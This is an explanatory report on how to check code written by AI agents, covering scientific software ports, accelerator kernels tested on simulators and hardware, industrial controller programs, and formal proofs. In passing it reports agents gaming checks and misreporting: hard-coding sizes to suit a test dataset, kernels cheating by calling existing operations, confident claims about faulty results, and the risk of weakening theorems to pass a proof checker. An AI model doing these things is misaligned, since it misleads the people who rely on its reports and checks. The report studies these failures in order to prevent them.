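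The C version of FESOM2 tracked the Fortran version closely over five years. Average sea-surface temperatures typically differed by 0.006 °C, and the deep ocean showed no drift. Sea-ice velocity was the exception, with a correlation of about 0.92. Chaos could in principle explain this by amplifying small rounding differences. But the GPU version also rounds differently from the C version, and the ice velocities in those two had a correlation of 0.9998 over a year. There may therefore still be a real difference between the C and Fortran versions, either in the ice code or in how they record the velocity. An ensemble of Fortran runs could help show whether chaos is enough to explain the lower correlation.

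Sadr and colleagues tested each part of ORB5X on one ordinary processor, then several, then one GPU, then several GPUs. Each stage adds a new source of error, so the stage where a failure first appears helps locate its cause. They accepted a change if it reduced the differences from the Fortran output, or left them unchanged while making the next step possible. This rule can fail when two mistakes partly cancel out, because correcting only one of them makes the differences larger. The final port matched the Fortran output almost to the limit of rounding in three standard test cases.

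The GAMESS conversion passed 612 test runs, 51 for each of 12 files, with no difference in the chemistry. Earlier, the first standard test had exposed a serious mistake. The old code packs four whole numbers into a space that it declares as a decimal number. The agent copied the declaration, but the packed numbers came out wrong in the new version. The first energy in the test was −61.29 instead of −37.17. The agent's own random trials had never reached the faulty code because they never filled the storage buffer. The agent then wrote a tool that restored selected old subroutines, and in five rounds it found the faulty one among 38. In total, six of the 55,916 new lines were wrong.

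Exact agreement can also be misleading. For three of the GAMESS files, the team had compiled both the old and the new version with the same wrong integer size. The outputs matched, but neither version was configured the way people would use it. The team noticed the mistake only after standardising the compiler settings. At least one set of expected results should therefore come from outside the process that tests the new code, as GAMESS's published results do.

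### Mistakes that agents make in scientific code

Several of these mistakes came from an agent's attempts to improve the code. In an earlier, failed attempt to port FESOM2, the agent replaced a lookup table with a simpler formula and treated a curved relationship as a straight line. Each change gave believable output and took a long time to track down. For the next attempt, Koldunov and colleagues told the agent to translate line by line and never to improve anything. Any difference from the original beyond rounding was then a mistake in the port, so nobody had to debate whether the new physics might be better.

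The agent also relied on descriptions of the code more than on the code itself. A comment gave the wrong value for a constant, and the agent repeated that value for several sessions while the simulation remained unstable. The team then required the agent to quote the file, line and value whenever it made a claim about a constant. A person who doesn't know Fortran can check the quote in seconds.

Array indexing is another common problem. Fortran arrays usually start at position 1 but can start anywhere, while C++ arrays start at 0. An agent that converts them carelessly may read the neighbouring grid cell, and the program will still run. Sadr and colleagues asked the agent to mark every intentional index shift with a comment and to list the tests most likely to expose a mistake.

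Changing code in small steps makes all these errors easier to find. In *Structuring agentic AI for HPC code modernization*, Marinov and Sfiligoi (2026) first asked a model to translate a solid-mechanics program of about 60,000 lines all at once. The result often failed to compile and failed mathematical tests. They succeeded when agents replaced one routine at a time and left the rest in Fortran. A bank could replace its modules the same way.

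### Eight research codes

The field report by Li and colleagues covers eight projects, mostly in computational biology, ranging from updating a package's installation process to rewriting whole programs. Agents delivered large gains. One rewrite combined 15 quality-control tools for genetic data and cut the processing time for a large dataset from over 15 hours to about 15 minutes.

But OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), a summary of the report, concludes that agents could not reliably tell whether their results were scientifically valid. They often expressed confidence in work that contained clear errors. In The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, Philip Ewels, who led the quality-control rewrite, calls agents "eloquent, convincing, and confidently wrong." He built a separate set of tests and never let the models judge their own accuracy.

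The individual examples show why plausible results are not enough. MHCflurry predicts which protein fragments the immune system might recognise. When agents moved it to a different machine-learning library, networks that looked identical gave different predictions, partly because the two libraries had different default settings. The team compared the versions on 315 cases and had two agents take turns as author and reviewer, since each caught errors that the other missed. It still took a lot of human questioning before the predictions matched.

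In another project, agents rewrote STAR, a program that matches fragments of genetic sequence to their place in a genome. The new version agreed with the original on more than 99.8% of 10,000 fragments from yeast. To get past 90% agreement, the team had to trace individual fragments through both programs. At the final rate of disagreement, a dataset of 100 million fragments would contain more than 100,000 differences.

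Agents also took shortcuts when the goal was speed. Asked to make the genome assembler hifiasm faster, an agent first proposed doing fewer rounds of error correction and hard-coding data structure sizes to suit the small test dataset. The researcher gave it more detailed instructions and tested the later versions on data the agent had not used during development. The best version was 25.1% faster on simulated data but only 14.7% faster on real human data.

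The checks can also contain mistakes. In a project to insert known mutations into genetic data, a faulty check reported a problem that didn't exist, and the agent changed the program in response. When a check fails, someone should confirm that the check is right before the agent changes the code.

An agent worked almost without human help in only one of the eight projects. It built its own tests and made a genetic data simulator about 31% faster, under the requirement that the output stay identical byte for byte. Checking that requirement takes no scientific judgement, which probably explains why the agent could work almost alone.

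The report collects experiences and does not measure how often agents succeed. The contributors described projects they had already finished, and the coordinators, who work at OpenAI, did not reproduce all the results. The models were also older than today's. One MHCflurry developer abandoned an attempt in early 2025 and thinks the task was practically impossible until models improved later that year. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but Cuadron and Gupta's more recent results, described earlier, suggest that agents' own tests still do little to identify which of their finished work is wrong.

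### New code without a reference

All four large ports had an original program to match. There is much less evidence on how well agents write new scientific code, which has no such original. Li and colleagues cite FrontierSWE, a benchmark of long and difficult programming projects that includes computational science. As of July 2026, agents had not fully completed any of its five tasks that involved building something from scratch. Newer models may do better, given how well GPT-6 Astra did at building database engines. But any benchmark needs a way to recognise a right answer, so even a high score would not show how agents perform when nobody can tell whether an answer is right.

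In a small comparison from the bayesm project, GPT-5.2 translated the existing functions with little guidance, and the results agreed with the original package within the limits the researchers had set. The researchers then had agents add two extensions, and neither was correct at first.

One of the extensions was the new method of generating draws. It should have taken large steps for quantities with a wide range of plausible values and small steps for those with a narrow range, but the agent had inverted the scale. This mistake was separate from the one that calibration exposed. The program passed on the first test model because all the quantities had similar ranges, so adjusting the overall step size compensated for the mistake. It failed on a second model, where one quantity's range was about nine times as wide as the others'. Test problems should therefore include quantities with very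 different ranges.

The other extension was a translation of a separate package, so its results could be checked against the original's. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the original's, but the averages for 11 of 14 coefficients were outside the accepted limit. The agent had replaced a rule that adapts to each coefficient with a single fixed number. Two sets of results can be highly correlated and still differ in level or scale.

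For the new turbulence model discussed earlier, a team could start with a manufactured solution to confirm that the code solves its equations at the expected order of accuracy, then add the energy and rotation checks. An agent can write most of these tests because the expected results come from mathematics, not from its own reading of the task. A specialist should set the acceptable limits before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to accept whatever the program produces. The team should make the final comparison against experimental measurements that nobody used to tune the model.

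## Testing code for new chips on simulators and real devices

Unlike a turbulence model, a kernel for a new accelerator usually has a known right answer. Most kernels perform standard operations that software for ordinary processors already performs, so the team can use differential testing, which compares the outputs of the two programs on the same inputs. But the team may not have a chip to run the kernel on, because early chips are scarce, and a simulator can leave out the behaviour that makes a kernel fail.

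### Why kernels for new chips are hard to write

An accelerator has many arithmetic units that work at once, next to small, fast memories. The full data sits in a larger, slower memory. A kernel therefore cuts the data into tiles that fit the fast memory, then copies each tile in, does the arithmetic and copies the result out. To save time, the chip copies the next tile while still working on the current one.

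Programmers often have to manage where data is stored and when each step runs on a new accelerator, whereas the hardware and compiler handle most of this on an ordinary processor. *AscendCraft* (Wen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules for Huawei's Ascend NPUs. Each core has one unit for single numbers, one for lists of numbers (vectors) and one for matrices, and all three can run at the same time. The program has to specify which memory holds each piece of data and pass data through queues so that no step starts before its input has arrived. The fast memory works in blocks of 32 bytes, and data that doesn't fill whole blocks needs special handling.

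Because of the block rule, a kernel can be right for one input and wrong for another. A row of 1,000 four-byte numbers takes 4,000 bytes, or exactly 125 blocks. A row of 1,001 four-byte numbers leaves its last block partly empty, as does a row of 1,000 two-byte numbers, which takes 62.5 blocks. The kernel needs extra code for these rows, and a test with 1,000 four-byte numbers would never run that code.

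Models have seen few kernels for new chips, so they invent things. *NPUEval* (Kalade and Schelle, 2025) tested models on an AMD NPU. Nearly every first attempt by DeepSeek V3 included a file that didn't exist in the researchers' tools, and none of its kernels passed. After one round of compiler error messages, 42% passed.

The rules can also change while the work is under way. In the FuriosaAI project described earlier (*A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop*), the agents listed 141 rules about what the chip and its language allow. After the company released a new compiler, the agents deliberately broke the rules again to see which errors still appeared. They confirmed 78 rules, rewrote 16 and dropped 2. They had no evidence from the new compiler to confirm or refute the other 45.

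### How often agents get kernels right

NPUEval (July 2025) provides an early baseline. Kalade and Schelle ran its 102 kernels on a laptop's NPU and compared them with Python versions. On the first attempt, the small model GPT-4o mini did best, with 58.8% correct. It wrote plain loops that handle one number at a time, while stronger models tried to use the vector unit and made up functions. When shown compiler errors for up to five rounds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 73.5%.

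Many of those correct kernels were of little use because they wasted the chip by ignoring its vector unit. Kalade and Schelle also measured the share of working time that each kernel spent on the vector unit, counting wrong kernels as zero. The average stayed at roughly 10% even with help, while good open-source kernels typically reach 10–30%. Showing the models examples of fast kernels raised most models' share but led to more mistakes. GPT-4.1's pass rate, for example, fell from 71.6% to 58.8%.

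The largest study is Meta's *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, December 2025), which reports on an agent that writes kernels for the company's MTIA chip. The researchers aimed to cover as many operations as possible in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, rather than to make them fast. They excluded operations that the chip doesn't support or that are hard to compare, such as those involving random numbers, and 568 remained.

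For each operation, the agent received PyTorch's short description and three handwritten example kernels, but no manual for the chip. The agent learned rules such as 32-byte alignment from error messages. A checking program first rejected forbidden code, including kernels in which the agent cheated by calling existing operations. The agent then compiled the kernel, ran it on a real chip and compared the output with that of PyTorch on an ordinary processor. If the kernel crashed, a debugger extracted details for the next attempt. With 200 chips, 95% of a run finished within two hours.

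A kernel counted as correct only if it passed every test for its operation, and there were more than 20,000 tests across all operations. The agent succeeded on 481 operations, or 84.7%. This figure pools many runs with two open models, while the better model reached 72.0% in a single standard run. Pooling is reasonable because the tests show which attempt succeeded, but every extra attempt is another chance for a wrong kernel to pass.

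Hammond and colleagues then recorded the inputs that each operation receives in four complete AI models and used them to test the finished kernels. Between 16% and 20% of the kernels that passed PyTorch's own tests failed at least one of the new tests. After the agent worked on the failures, 87–100% passed, depending on the model. A team that uses only a standard test suite, even a large one, will therefore probably accept many faulty kernels.

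Later studies raised the scores by giving agents more help. In January 2026, Wen and colleagues had a model write each kernel in a small Python-like language that leaves out details such as alignment. The model then translated the program into Ascend C in up to four steps, compiling after each. This produced 47 correct kernels out of 52 (90.4%). In an earlier study with the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote Ascend C directly and got 13.0% right. The 52 kernels don't include matrix multiplication or convolution, two of the most important operations in AI. Pooling kernels, which summarise neighbouring values and need care at the edges, had the lowest score, with four out of six correct.

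The intermediate language may also help reviewers. Someone who knows Python could check whether the short program describes the right calculation, although the translation can still introduce mistakes.

In September 2026, *From Experience to Expertise* reported on an agent that keeps notes on what it learns from each kernel. Each time the agent looks up notes, it must record which ones it used. Notes that contributed to a correct or faster kernel move up in later searches, and notes that prove useful for several operations become standing rules in every prompt. With up to 30 attempts per operation, the open model GLM-5.2 solved 42.0% of 88 operations without notes and 95.5% with them. The agent solved 38.9% of the 18 hardest kernels when it started with them and 77.8% when it worked on 25 easier ones first.

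It is less clear how much documentation helps. Hammond and colleagues found that simple prompts without chip documentation worked best. But the FuriosaAI case study cites an experiment on another little-documented kernel language, in which selected documentation raised correctness from 5.8% to 37.3%. *Beyond Experience* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that notes alone aren't enough, since an agent rarely tries a mechanism it has no information about. Its system searches manuals and code libraries and gives the agent only the small part relevant to its task. These findings would be consistent if a few relevant pages help but a whole manual makes results worse.

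| Study | Chip | Kernels | Help for the agent | Best share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalade and Schelle, July 2025 | AMD NPU | 102 | Up to five rounds of compiler errors | 73.5% |
| Hammond and colleagues, December 2025 | Meta MTIA | 568 | Three examples, error messages, repeated runs | 84.7% |
| Wen and colleagues, January 2026 | Huawei Ascend | 52 | An intermediate language and expert examples | 90.4% |
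| *From Experience to Expertise*, September 2026 | Huawei Ascend | 88 | Notes from earlier kernels, up to 30 attempts | 95.5% |

The rows use different tasks, so the rise from 73.5% to 95.5% doesn't measure progress precisely. The agent with notes did worse on 16 more complex operations from another library, solving 11 with GLM-5.2 and 13 with the newer GLM-5.3.

Researchers have also tested frontier models from the second half of 2026, mostly on making kernels faster. In November, *AscendGYM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on speeding up 17 working Ascend kernels. GPT-5.6 produced at least one correct new version of every kernel with each of three agent programs. But the average speedup was 1.69 times with OpenAI's Codex and only 1.05 times with Anthropic's Claude Code. About 70% of all combinations of model and agent program achieved less than 1.2 times. A perfect pass rate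 means less here than in the other studies, because the agents started with correct kernels and could pass by barely changing them.

The FuriosaAI project used newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, in a competition in September 2026. In 12 days, the agents made three kernels on average 9.3 times as fast as the official versions and came seventh of 79 teams. Each kernel took at most 25% longer than the chip needs just to read the AI model's weights from memory. Current models can evidently learn an unfamiliar chip well if they can experiment on it. But three kernels are too few to estimate how often the models make mistakes.

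### What each kind of simulator can show

All these agents depended on running their kernels many times. When real chips are scarce, some of those runs must use a simulator.

| Where the kernel runs | What it reproduces | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Functional simulator | The result of each operation, often one operation at a time | Speed, and faults that depend on timing |
| Emulator | The chip's instructions, so the same compiled program runs | Usually the exact timing |
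| Cycle-accurate simulator | The chip's state at every tick of its clock | Anything the model of the chip leaves out; large inputs, because it is slow |
| Hardware in the loop | The real chip or controller, with simulated surroundings | Errors in the simulated surroundings; rare faults |

A sensible order is to start with the quickest check, compiling, which takes seconds and catches invented functions. A functional simulator can then find errors in the arithmetic or in the positions the kernel reads from. The team should save the real chip for kernels that pass both. Kalade and Schelle chose a chip found in ordinary laptops, partly because simulators are typically much slower than real hardware and so leave an agent fewer attempts.

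### One kernel from reference to device

Softmax is a good example because AI models use it constantly and it is easy to get slightly wrong. It turns a row of n numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

share(i) = exp(x(i) − m) / [exp(x(1) − m) + … + exp(x(n) − m)]

Here m is the largest number in the row. Subtracting it keeps the exponentials from becoming too large for the computer to store, and doesn't change the answer because every term is scaled by the same factor. The reference takes a few lines of Python.

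The team should then choose each test's inputs to catch a particular mistake, because almost any kernel would pass a test on a conveniently sized array of random numbers near zero.

| Test input | Right result | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rows on a chip with 32 cores | 100 finished rows | Leftover rows that no core handles |
| A row of 1,001 zeros | 1/1,001 everywhere | Treating the empty space in the last block as data |
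| A row containing only 100 and 99 | 0.731 and 0.269 | Forgetting to subtract m |
| 5,000 numbers, all 0 except the last, which is 100 | Almost exactly 1 for the last, almost 0 elsewhere | Finding m in the first tile only |
| A row in which every number is −200 | 1/n everywhere | Starting the search for m at 0 |

The team should repeat these tests in every number format the kernel accepts. In the common four-byte format, exp(x) becomes too large to store when x exceeds about 88.7. In float16, a two-byte format, the limit is about 11.

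The first row of the table comes from a real program, an example softmax printed by Wen and colleagues. It divides the number of input rows by 32 and rounds down to decide how many each core handles. With 100 input rows, each core handles three, and the last four are never calculated. The example is probably meant for sizes that divide evenly, but an agent could copy the pattern into a kernel that has to accept any size.

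A loose tolerance can also let wrong kernels pass. NPUEval allows an error of 0.03 in each softmax value, but for the row of 1,001 zeros, every correct value is about 0.001, so a kernel that returned only zeros would be within the limit. The team can add a check that each output row sums to 1, which would also catch a kernel that counts seven zeros of padding as data, because its output for that row would sum to about 0.993.

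A functional simulator can run all these tests and expose all these mistakes, but it can't expose a missing synchronisation instruction. *AccelSync* (An, Wang and Qian, 2026) explains this with a softmax kernel for an Ascend chip. The vector unit computes m and writes it to the fast memory, and the scalar unit reads it from there. The two units run at the same time, so the kernel needs an instruction that makes the scalar unit wait for the vector unit. Without it, the scalar unit may read whatever was in that position before. The simulator runs the steps one after another on an ordinary processor, so m is always ready and the test always passes.

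The result may look right even on the real chip. Suppose the row is 100 and 99, and the old value in memory is 98. The kernel calculates exp(2) and exp(1), and the shares are still 0.731 and 0.269, because subtracting the same number from every entry doesn't change them. If the old value is 0, exp(100) is too large to store, and the output is meaningless. If the old value is 300, both exponentials are too small to store, and the kernel divides zero by zero. The fault therefore appears only if the timing makes the kernel read the old value and that value is so far from the true maximum that the format can't hold the exponentials.

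An and colleagues planted 688 synchronisation faults in kernels, and comparing results on the simulator caught none of them. They also ran a small test kernel on a real Ascend chip. It gave the right answer in all 30 runs with the waiting instruction, but in only 9 of 29 runs without it, when the output ranged from 336 to 1,993 instead of being 336.2. After an update to the chip's driver, both versions of the kernel returned meaningless values, so the researchers couldn't repeat the experiment and don't regard the fault as confirmed on hardware.

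A team should run each kernel many times on the chip, with different data in memory before each run. A fault that spoils two runs in three will show up almost at once, but the team needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that spoils one run in 1,000.

A program that reads the code is a useful addition to testing. An and colleagues' checker lists every case in which one unit writes data that another reads, and reports those with no instruction to keep the write and read in order. It takes a few milliseconds per kernel and found all 688 planted faults, though these were all of the kind it looks for. It flagged 3 of 6,292 kernels in Huawei's library but 23 of 120 written by older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models probably omit fewer of these instructions, but they may still omit some. The next section covers what such a method can prove.

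Agents can find such faults themselves if they have access to the chip. In *From Experience to Expertise*, one kernel for a complex operation froze whenever it processed several items, because signals between the matrix and vector cores didn't match. When the agent reduced the problem to a single item, the kernel returned a wrong answer instead of freezing, and the agent could investigate that. It then found that the softmax step was receiving only zeros. The fixes included making the kernel wait until a matrix result was fully written. The first correct version took 23 attempts.

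Speed also has to be measured on the chip. In the FuriosaAI project, the compiler's own schedule failed to predict small improvements. One test kernel that only read data from memory ran 1.47 times as fast on both halves of the chip as on one, so the halves evidently shared some resource. Measurements on the chip were noisy too: two readings of identical code differed by up to 1%, and typical improvements to one kernel were only 1.5–3%. The agents therefore compared each new version with the best existing one in up to 11 pairs of runs:

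g = ln(score of the new version / score of the old version)

z = average of g / standard error of that average

They accepted a change if z was at least 1.64. About one in 20 useless changes would pass this test by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of changes will accept some useless ones. That wastes little as long as each version also passes the correctness tests.

### Industrial controllers in a simulated factory

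A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that runs machines such as conveyors and robot grippers. Its programs often use special languages, and testing them on real equipment can damage it or injure people. The expected output is also harder to define for a PLC program than for a kernel, because the right command depends on how the machine responded to the last one.

A simulated factory can supply those responses. The program reads the sensors and sends commands, the simulator works out how the machines and workpieces move, and the cycle repeats many times a second with new sensor values. Suppose a gripper takes between 0.4 and 0.9 seconds to close. A program that waits half a second before lifting will work on a fast gripper but will leave the part behind on a slow one. Reading the commands wouldn't reveal the error, since they are in the right order. The program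 should have waited for the sensor that confirms the grip.

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) tested six models on 100 tasks of this kind. It ran each program under several conditions, such as faster or slower equipment, for 473 cases in all. The models had one attempt at each task, without tools or feedback. GPT-5.5 completed 84% of both the easy cases, which involve a single function, and the medium cases, which combine several functions in one job. It completed only 25% of the hard cases, in which independent jobs share equipment. A coding agent that could test its program in the simulator would presumably do better, and newer models are stronger.

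The researchers counted safety violations separately because a program can finish its job and still move a machine when it shouldn't. GPT-5.5's programs did something unsafe in 65% of the hard motion cases that ran. A simple check of the code's form and its connections to the machines accepted nearly all the model's programs, but 37% of the accepted cases ended in failure or a safety violation.

Kim and colleagues also tried four systems that check their own programs before submitting them, and found no consistent improvement. In one case, a program had to hand a part to a receiving device. The system had written both the program and the properties it was checked against, and both required the receiver to confirm that it had the part before the gripper let go. But the receiver could only confirm this after the gripper had let go, so the program waited forever. The program passed the system's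 checks because they contained the same mistake. The simulator exposed the mistake because the system had not written the simulator's model of the receiver.

A team would normally add a hardware-in-the-loop test before connecting such a program to real machines. The actual controller runs the program while a computer simulates the sensors and motors. This tests the controller's timing and its version of the programming language without letting a faulty program move a real machine.

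### Checking the simulator itself

A simulator is also a program, so it can be wrong. PLCWorld's creators tested theirs from several directions:

- Four practitioners reviewed the tasks, which led to changes in 18 of them.
- Correct programs passed in all 473 cases, and so did 72 alternative programs in every case the researchers tried.
- All 542 programs with deliberate mistakes triggered the rule meant to catch them.
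- In 5,570 comparisons with a separate system for running PLC programs, the detailed behaviour matched 5,552 times and the verdicts always agreed.

These checks show that the simulator runs programs and applies its rules consistently. But the researchers never compared its simulated machines with physical equipment. If real grippers sometimes slip, or take longer than the specification allows, the simulator won't show it.

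A chip team can validate a simulator directly by running a sample of programs on both the simulator and the real device. It could randomly pick 200 kernels written by its agents. Suppose that 180 pass in the simulator and 9 of those fail on the chip. About 5% of the simulator's passes are then wrong, and Wilson's formula, introduced earlier, gives a range of about 3–9%. The team should choose the kernels before seeing how they perform, and should also run the ones that fail in the simulator on the chip. If some of these work there, the simulator may be too strict, or the kernels may have passed by luck, like the softmax that read an old value of 98.

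For every difference between the simulator and the chip, the team should record the kernel, the input, both outputs, the versions of the simulator, compiler and driver, and the cause once someone has found it. The team can then tell which passing results from the simulator to rely on. If seven of the nine failures came from missing synchronisation, the team can still trust the simulator for kernels that use only one unit, and require a test on the chip for all the others. The team will need to rerun the sample after each update, because An and colleagues and the FuriosaAI project both found that a new driver or compiler can change the chip's behaviour.

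The same applies to tools that check code without running it. When An and colleagues adapted their checker to a chip from Cambricon, another Chinese manufacturer, it first reported ten faults in the company's library. All ten were false alarms, mostly because the checker's model of the chip lacked some synchronisation instructions or couldn't follow them through loops.

### When the chip does not exist yet

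Companies want kernels ready before a new chip leaves the factory, when they can test them only on a simulator. Hammond and colleagues ran their agent once on an emulator of a future MTIA chip, and its kernels passed all the tests for 73.1% of the operations. The same model had reached 72.0% in a single standard run on the existing chip, so the lack of hardware didn't noticeably limit the agent. No test could yet show whether the kernels will work on the finished chip.

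Comparing a kernel's output in the emulator with PyTorch's results on an ordinary processor will expose a wrong formula, because PyTorch's results don't depend on the new chip or its designers. The model of the chip inside the emulator is less independent, because the emulator's developers usually work from the same documents as the chip's designers and can ask them when something is unclear. If both groups wrongly assume that one unit's results are immediately available to another, the emulator will behave that way and the agent will learn to leave out the waiting instruction. Kernels without it will pass in the emulator, but many may fail together when the chip arrives.

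More tests in the same emulator won't help with this. A second simulator might help if a separate team writes it from the published specification without looking at the first. Any disagreement between the two would then show that the specification is unclear or that someone has misread it. The company can also load the chip's circuit design onto programmable chips, which then behave like the new chip but run more slowly. Tests on these chips give stronger evidence because the factory will build the new chip from the same design, including any mistakes in it. They still can't reveal problems that arise in manufacturing or only at full speed.

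Hammond and colleagues also told the engineers working on the future chip, who could still change it, about the compiler errors and missing features their agent encountered. Until the first chips arrive, the team can have the agent add a waiting instruction wherever the documents leave any doubt, even if this makes the kernels slower. The team can then rerun every saved test on the real chips and remove those instructions one at a time.

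## Proving code correct with formal methods

A test covers only the inputs it runs, and can miss a timing fault even on those. An and colleagues' synchronisation checker avoids this problem by analysing the code instead of running it. Formal verification does the same for a program's results, using a machine-checked mathematical proof that the code meets its specification for every permitted input.

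The bank's interest routine should divide a balance by 240 and drop any fraction of a cent. It could pass a million tests and still be wrong for a balance nobody tried, whereas a proof would cover every balance that fits in the field.

The proof would still rest on three assumptions. The specification must be right, since a proof about a 360-day year is no use if the bank promised its customers a 365-day one. The formal semantics, a model of the language or chip, must correctly describe what each instruction does. And the checker, the software that accepts or rejects the proof, must not accept a false proof. The proof also doesn't cover anything the specification leaves out, such as speed.

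### Four techniques

Dafny, a programming language, and Verus, a tool for Rust, are automatic program verifiers. The programmer states what must be true before and after a function runs. For each loop, the programmer also writes an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. The verifier turns all this into formulas and gives them to a solver, which searches for a proof or a counterexample. For example, the softmax kernel in the previous section needs m, the largest number in a row. A suitable invariant for the loop that finds it is that, after k numbers,

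m is one of x(1), …, x(k), and none of these numbers is larger than m

To prove that an agent's loop sets m to the largest number in a row, the verifier uses the claim that m is the largest number read so far. It checks that the claim holds after the first number, that each further pass preserves it, and that at the end of the row it implies m is the largest number in the row. If the agent starts m at 0, the first check fails because 0 may not be in the row. The solver can return a row containing only −200 as a counterexample.

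In a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, a person or a model writes the proof and the checker verifies every step. Suppose a loop adds up the numbers from 1 to n, and the specification gives the total as n(n + 1)/2. The formula is right for n = 1. If it is right for some n, the next pass of the loop gives

n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2

which is the formula for n + 1. These two steps cover every n, but only if numbers can grow without limit. A signed 32-bit integer overflows at n = 65,536, so a proof about a real program also needs an upper limit on n.

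A model checker explores every state that a system can reach. In the previous section's example, the gripper program and the receiving device each waited for the other to act first. The gripper is open or closed and the confirmation is on or off, so the system has four possible states. If the gripper starts closed and the confirmation starts off, the model checker finds no step that either device can take, and reports that the gripper never opens. But each additional on/off signal doubles the number of possible states, and 30 signals allow about a billion. Some tools therefore explore only a fixed number of steps, and can miss a fault that takes more steps to appear.

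An equivalence checker uses a solver to search for an input on which two programs give different outputs. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the programs are equivalent. In Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, three leading models from late 2025 translated a C function that returns n + 1 into a Python function that does the same. They missed that for the largest 32-bit integer, 2,147,483,647, Python returns the next number, while C leaves the result undefined. A solver can find that value directly, and someone then has to decide whether the C program could receive it. A solver could also find that a balance of $9,999.60 gives different results under two rounding rules, without trying hundreds of random balances.

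### The case for a checker instead of a reviewer

A human reviewer has to understand the code, but a proof checker can accept or reject a proof regardless of who wrote the code or what language it is in. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs an ideal task for AI models. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Once a proof passes, people could ignore the code, as they already ignore the machine code that a compiler produces. Kleppmann expects specifications to become the main difficulty, because reading and writing them still takes expertise.

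A formal proof would help a team that can't read Ascend C. Whoever approves a matrix kernel would have to understand the definition of matrix multiplication, but not the kernel. The definition also stays the same when an agent rewrites the kernel to make it faster, so nobody has to review the definition again.

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura (2026) makes a similar case, though as Lean's creator he has a stake in it. He wants the checker to be independent of the company that supplies the AI, and a few thousand lines long so that people can audit all of it. He also suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. The model would then write a fast version and prove the two equivalent. Earlier sections recommended the same kind of program as a reference for tests.

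De Moura adds that nobody can game a proof, which is true only if the agent can't change what it has to prove. An agent with access to the file could weaken the theorem, add an unproved assumption or leave a placeholder where the proof should be. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) therefore fix the theorem before the agent starts, and accept a proof only if it has no placeholders and uses no assumptions outside an approved list. A team can adopt both rules without understanding the proof.

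### How well models write proofs

When Kleppmann wrote, a specialist still had to guide the process. By then, *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) had tested how often models could write a program together with a proof that it meets a given specification. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 76.4% of the time in Dafny but 30.7% in Verus. On a separate set of 4,006 Lean tasks, it solved 38.0%.

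Two other benchmarks from 2025 were harder. In VERINA, which has 189 Lean tasks, the best model proved 4.9% of the theorems on its first attempt. In CLEVER, a model must write a specification from an English description, prove it equivalent to a human-written one, write the program, and prove the program correct. The best systems completed all four steps for one of the 161 tasks.

Scores then rose quickly. In March 2026, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues reported in *WybeCoder* that GPT-5 could write and verify programs for 64.6% of the VERINA tasks when 16 agents worked on each. The table compares early results with the best ones from 2026. The CLEVER result comes from *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), and the others come from Ganguly and colleagues.

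| Benchmark | Task | Early result | Best 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | Settle 189 statements about given programs | 4.9% | 100% |
| AlgoVeri | Settle 77 statements about classic algorithms | 5–23% | 100% |
| NTP4VC | Settle 600 statements from real verification projects | 0–3% | 99.5% |
| CLEVER | Write the specification, the program and both proofs | 1 of 161 | 59 of 161 |
| AEGIS | Prove 2,000 statements about translated Rust programs | – | 52.7% |

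A model settles a statement by proving it either true or false. The early figures count only statements proved true, so the comparison slightly exaggerates the progress. On NTP4VC, for instance, Ganguly and colleagues' system proved 588 statements and refuted nine. The system used Anthropic's Fable 5 without further training. An agent could start other agents to try different approaches, and the hardest proofs took more than 300 agents.

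The AEGIS result is a better guide to ordinary code. Ganguly and colleagues had a model solve programming puzzles in Rust, then used a conversion tool to turn the solutions into Lean. Proofs about these programs have to deal with overflow, array limits and nested loops, which don't arise in a simple mathematical definition. Within 30 minutes per statement, the system proved 84.1% of the statements about special cases but only 31.0% of those that specified a function's full contract. It couldn't prove that a 66-line sorting program always finishes without an error. A failed attempt doesn't show that the program is wrong, so a team would have to go back to testing for nearly half of all the statements.

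Proof languages are themselves low-resource. De Moura counts just over 8,000 GitHub repositories with Lean code, fewer than Racket has. This scarcity held older models back. GPT-4o, for example, produced valid Rocq for only 14.6% of the specifications in a test described below. The recent Lean scores suggest that scarce examples matter less when a checker can identify exactly which step failed, but companies' in-house languages rarely have such a checker.

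### A correct proof of the wrong statement

As the sorting example in an earlier section showed, an empty list passes a check that asks only for ordered output. A specification with the same gap would let an agent write a program that always returns an empty list, prove it correct and pass the checker. Adding conditions rules out this program but lets others through:

| Condition added to the specification | A program that still passes | Its output for 3, 1, 1 |
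|---|---|---|
| None | Return nothing | (empty) |
| The output is as long as the input | Return only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every output value occurs in the input | Repeat the smallest value | 1, 1, 1 |
| Every input value occurs in the output | List each value once, then repeat the largest | 1, 3, 3 |
| Each value occurs equally often in both | Only a correct sort | 1, 1, 3 |

The last condition makes the three above it unnecessary, and someone who has never seen the program can understand it.

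A proof's title can also suggest more than the theorem proves. One of the programs that Ganguly and colleagues verified sorts the values at even positions in ascending order and those at odd positions in descending order. The theorem states only that the program finishes and that its output is as long as its input. A program that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem. The proof is over 300 lines long, but the reviewer needs to read only the theorem.

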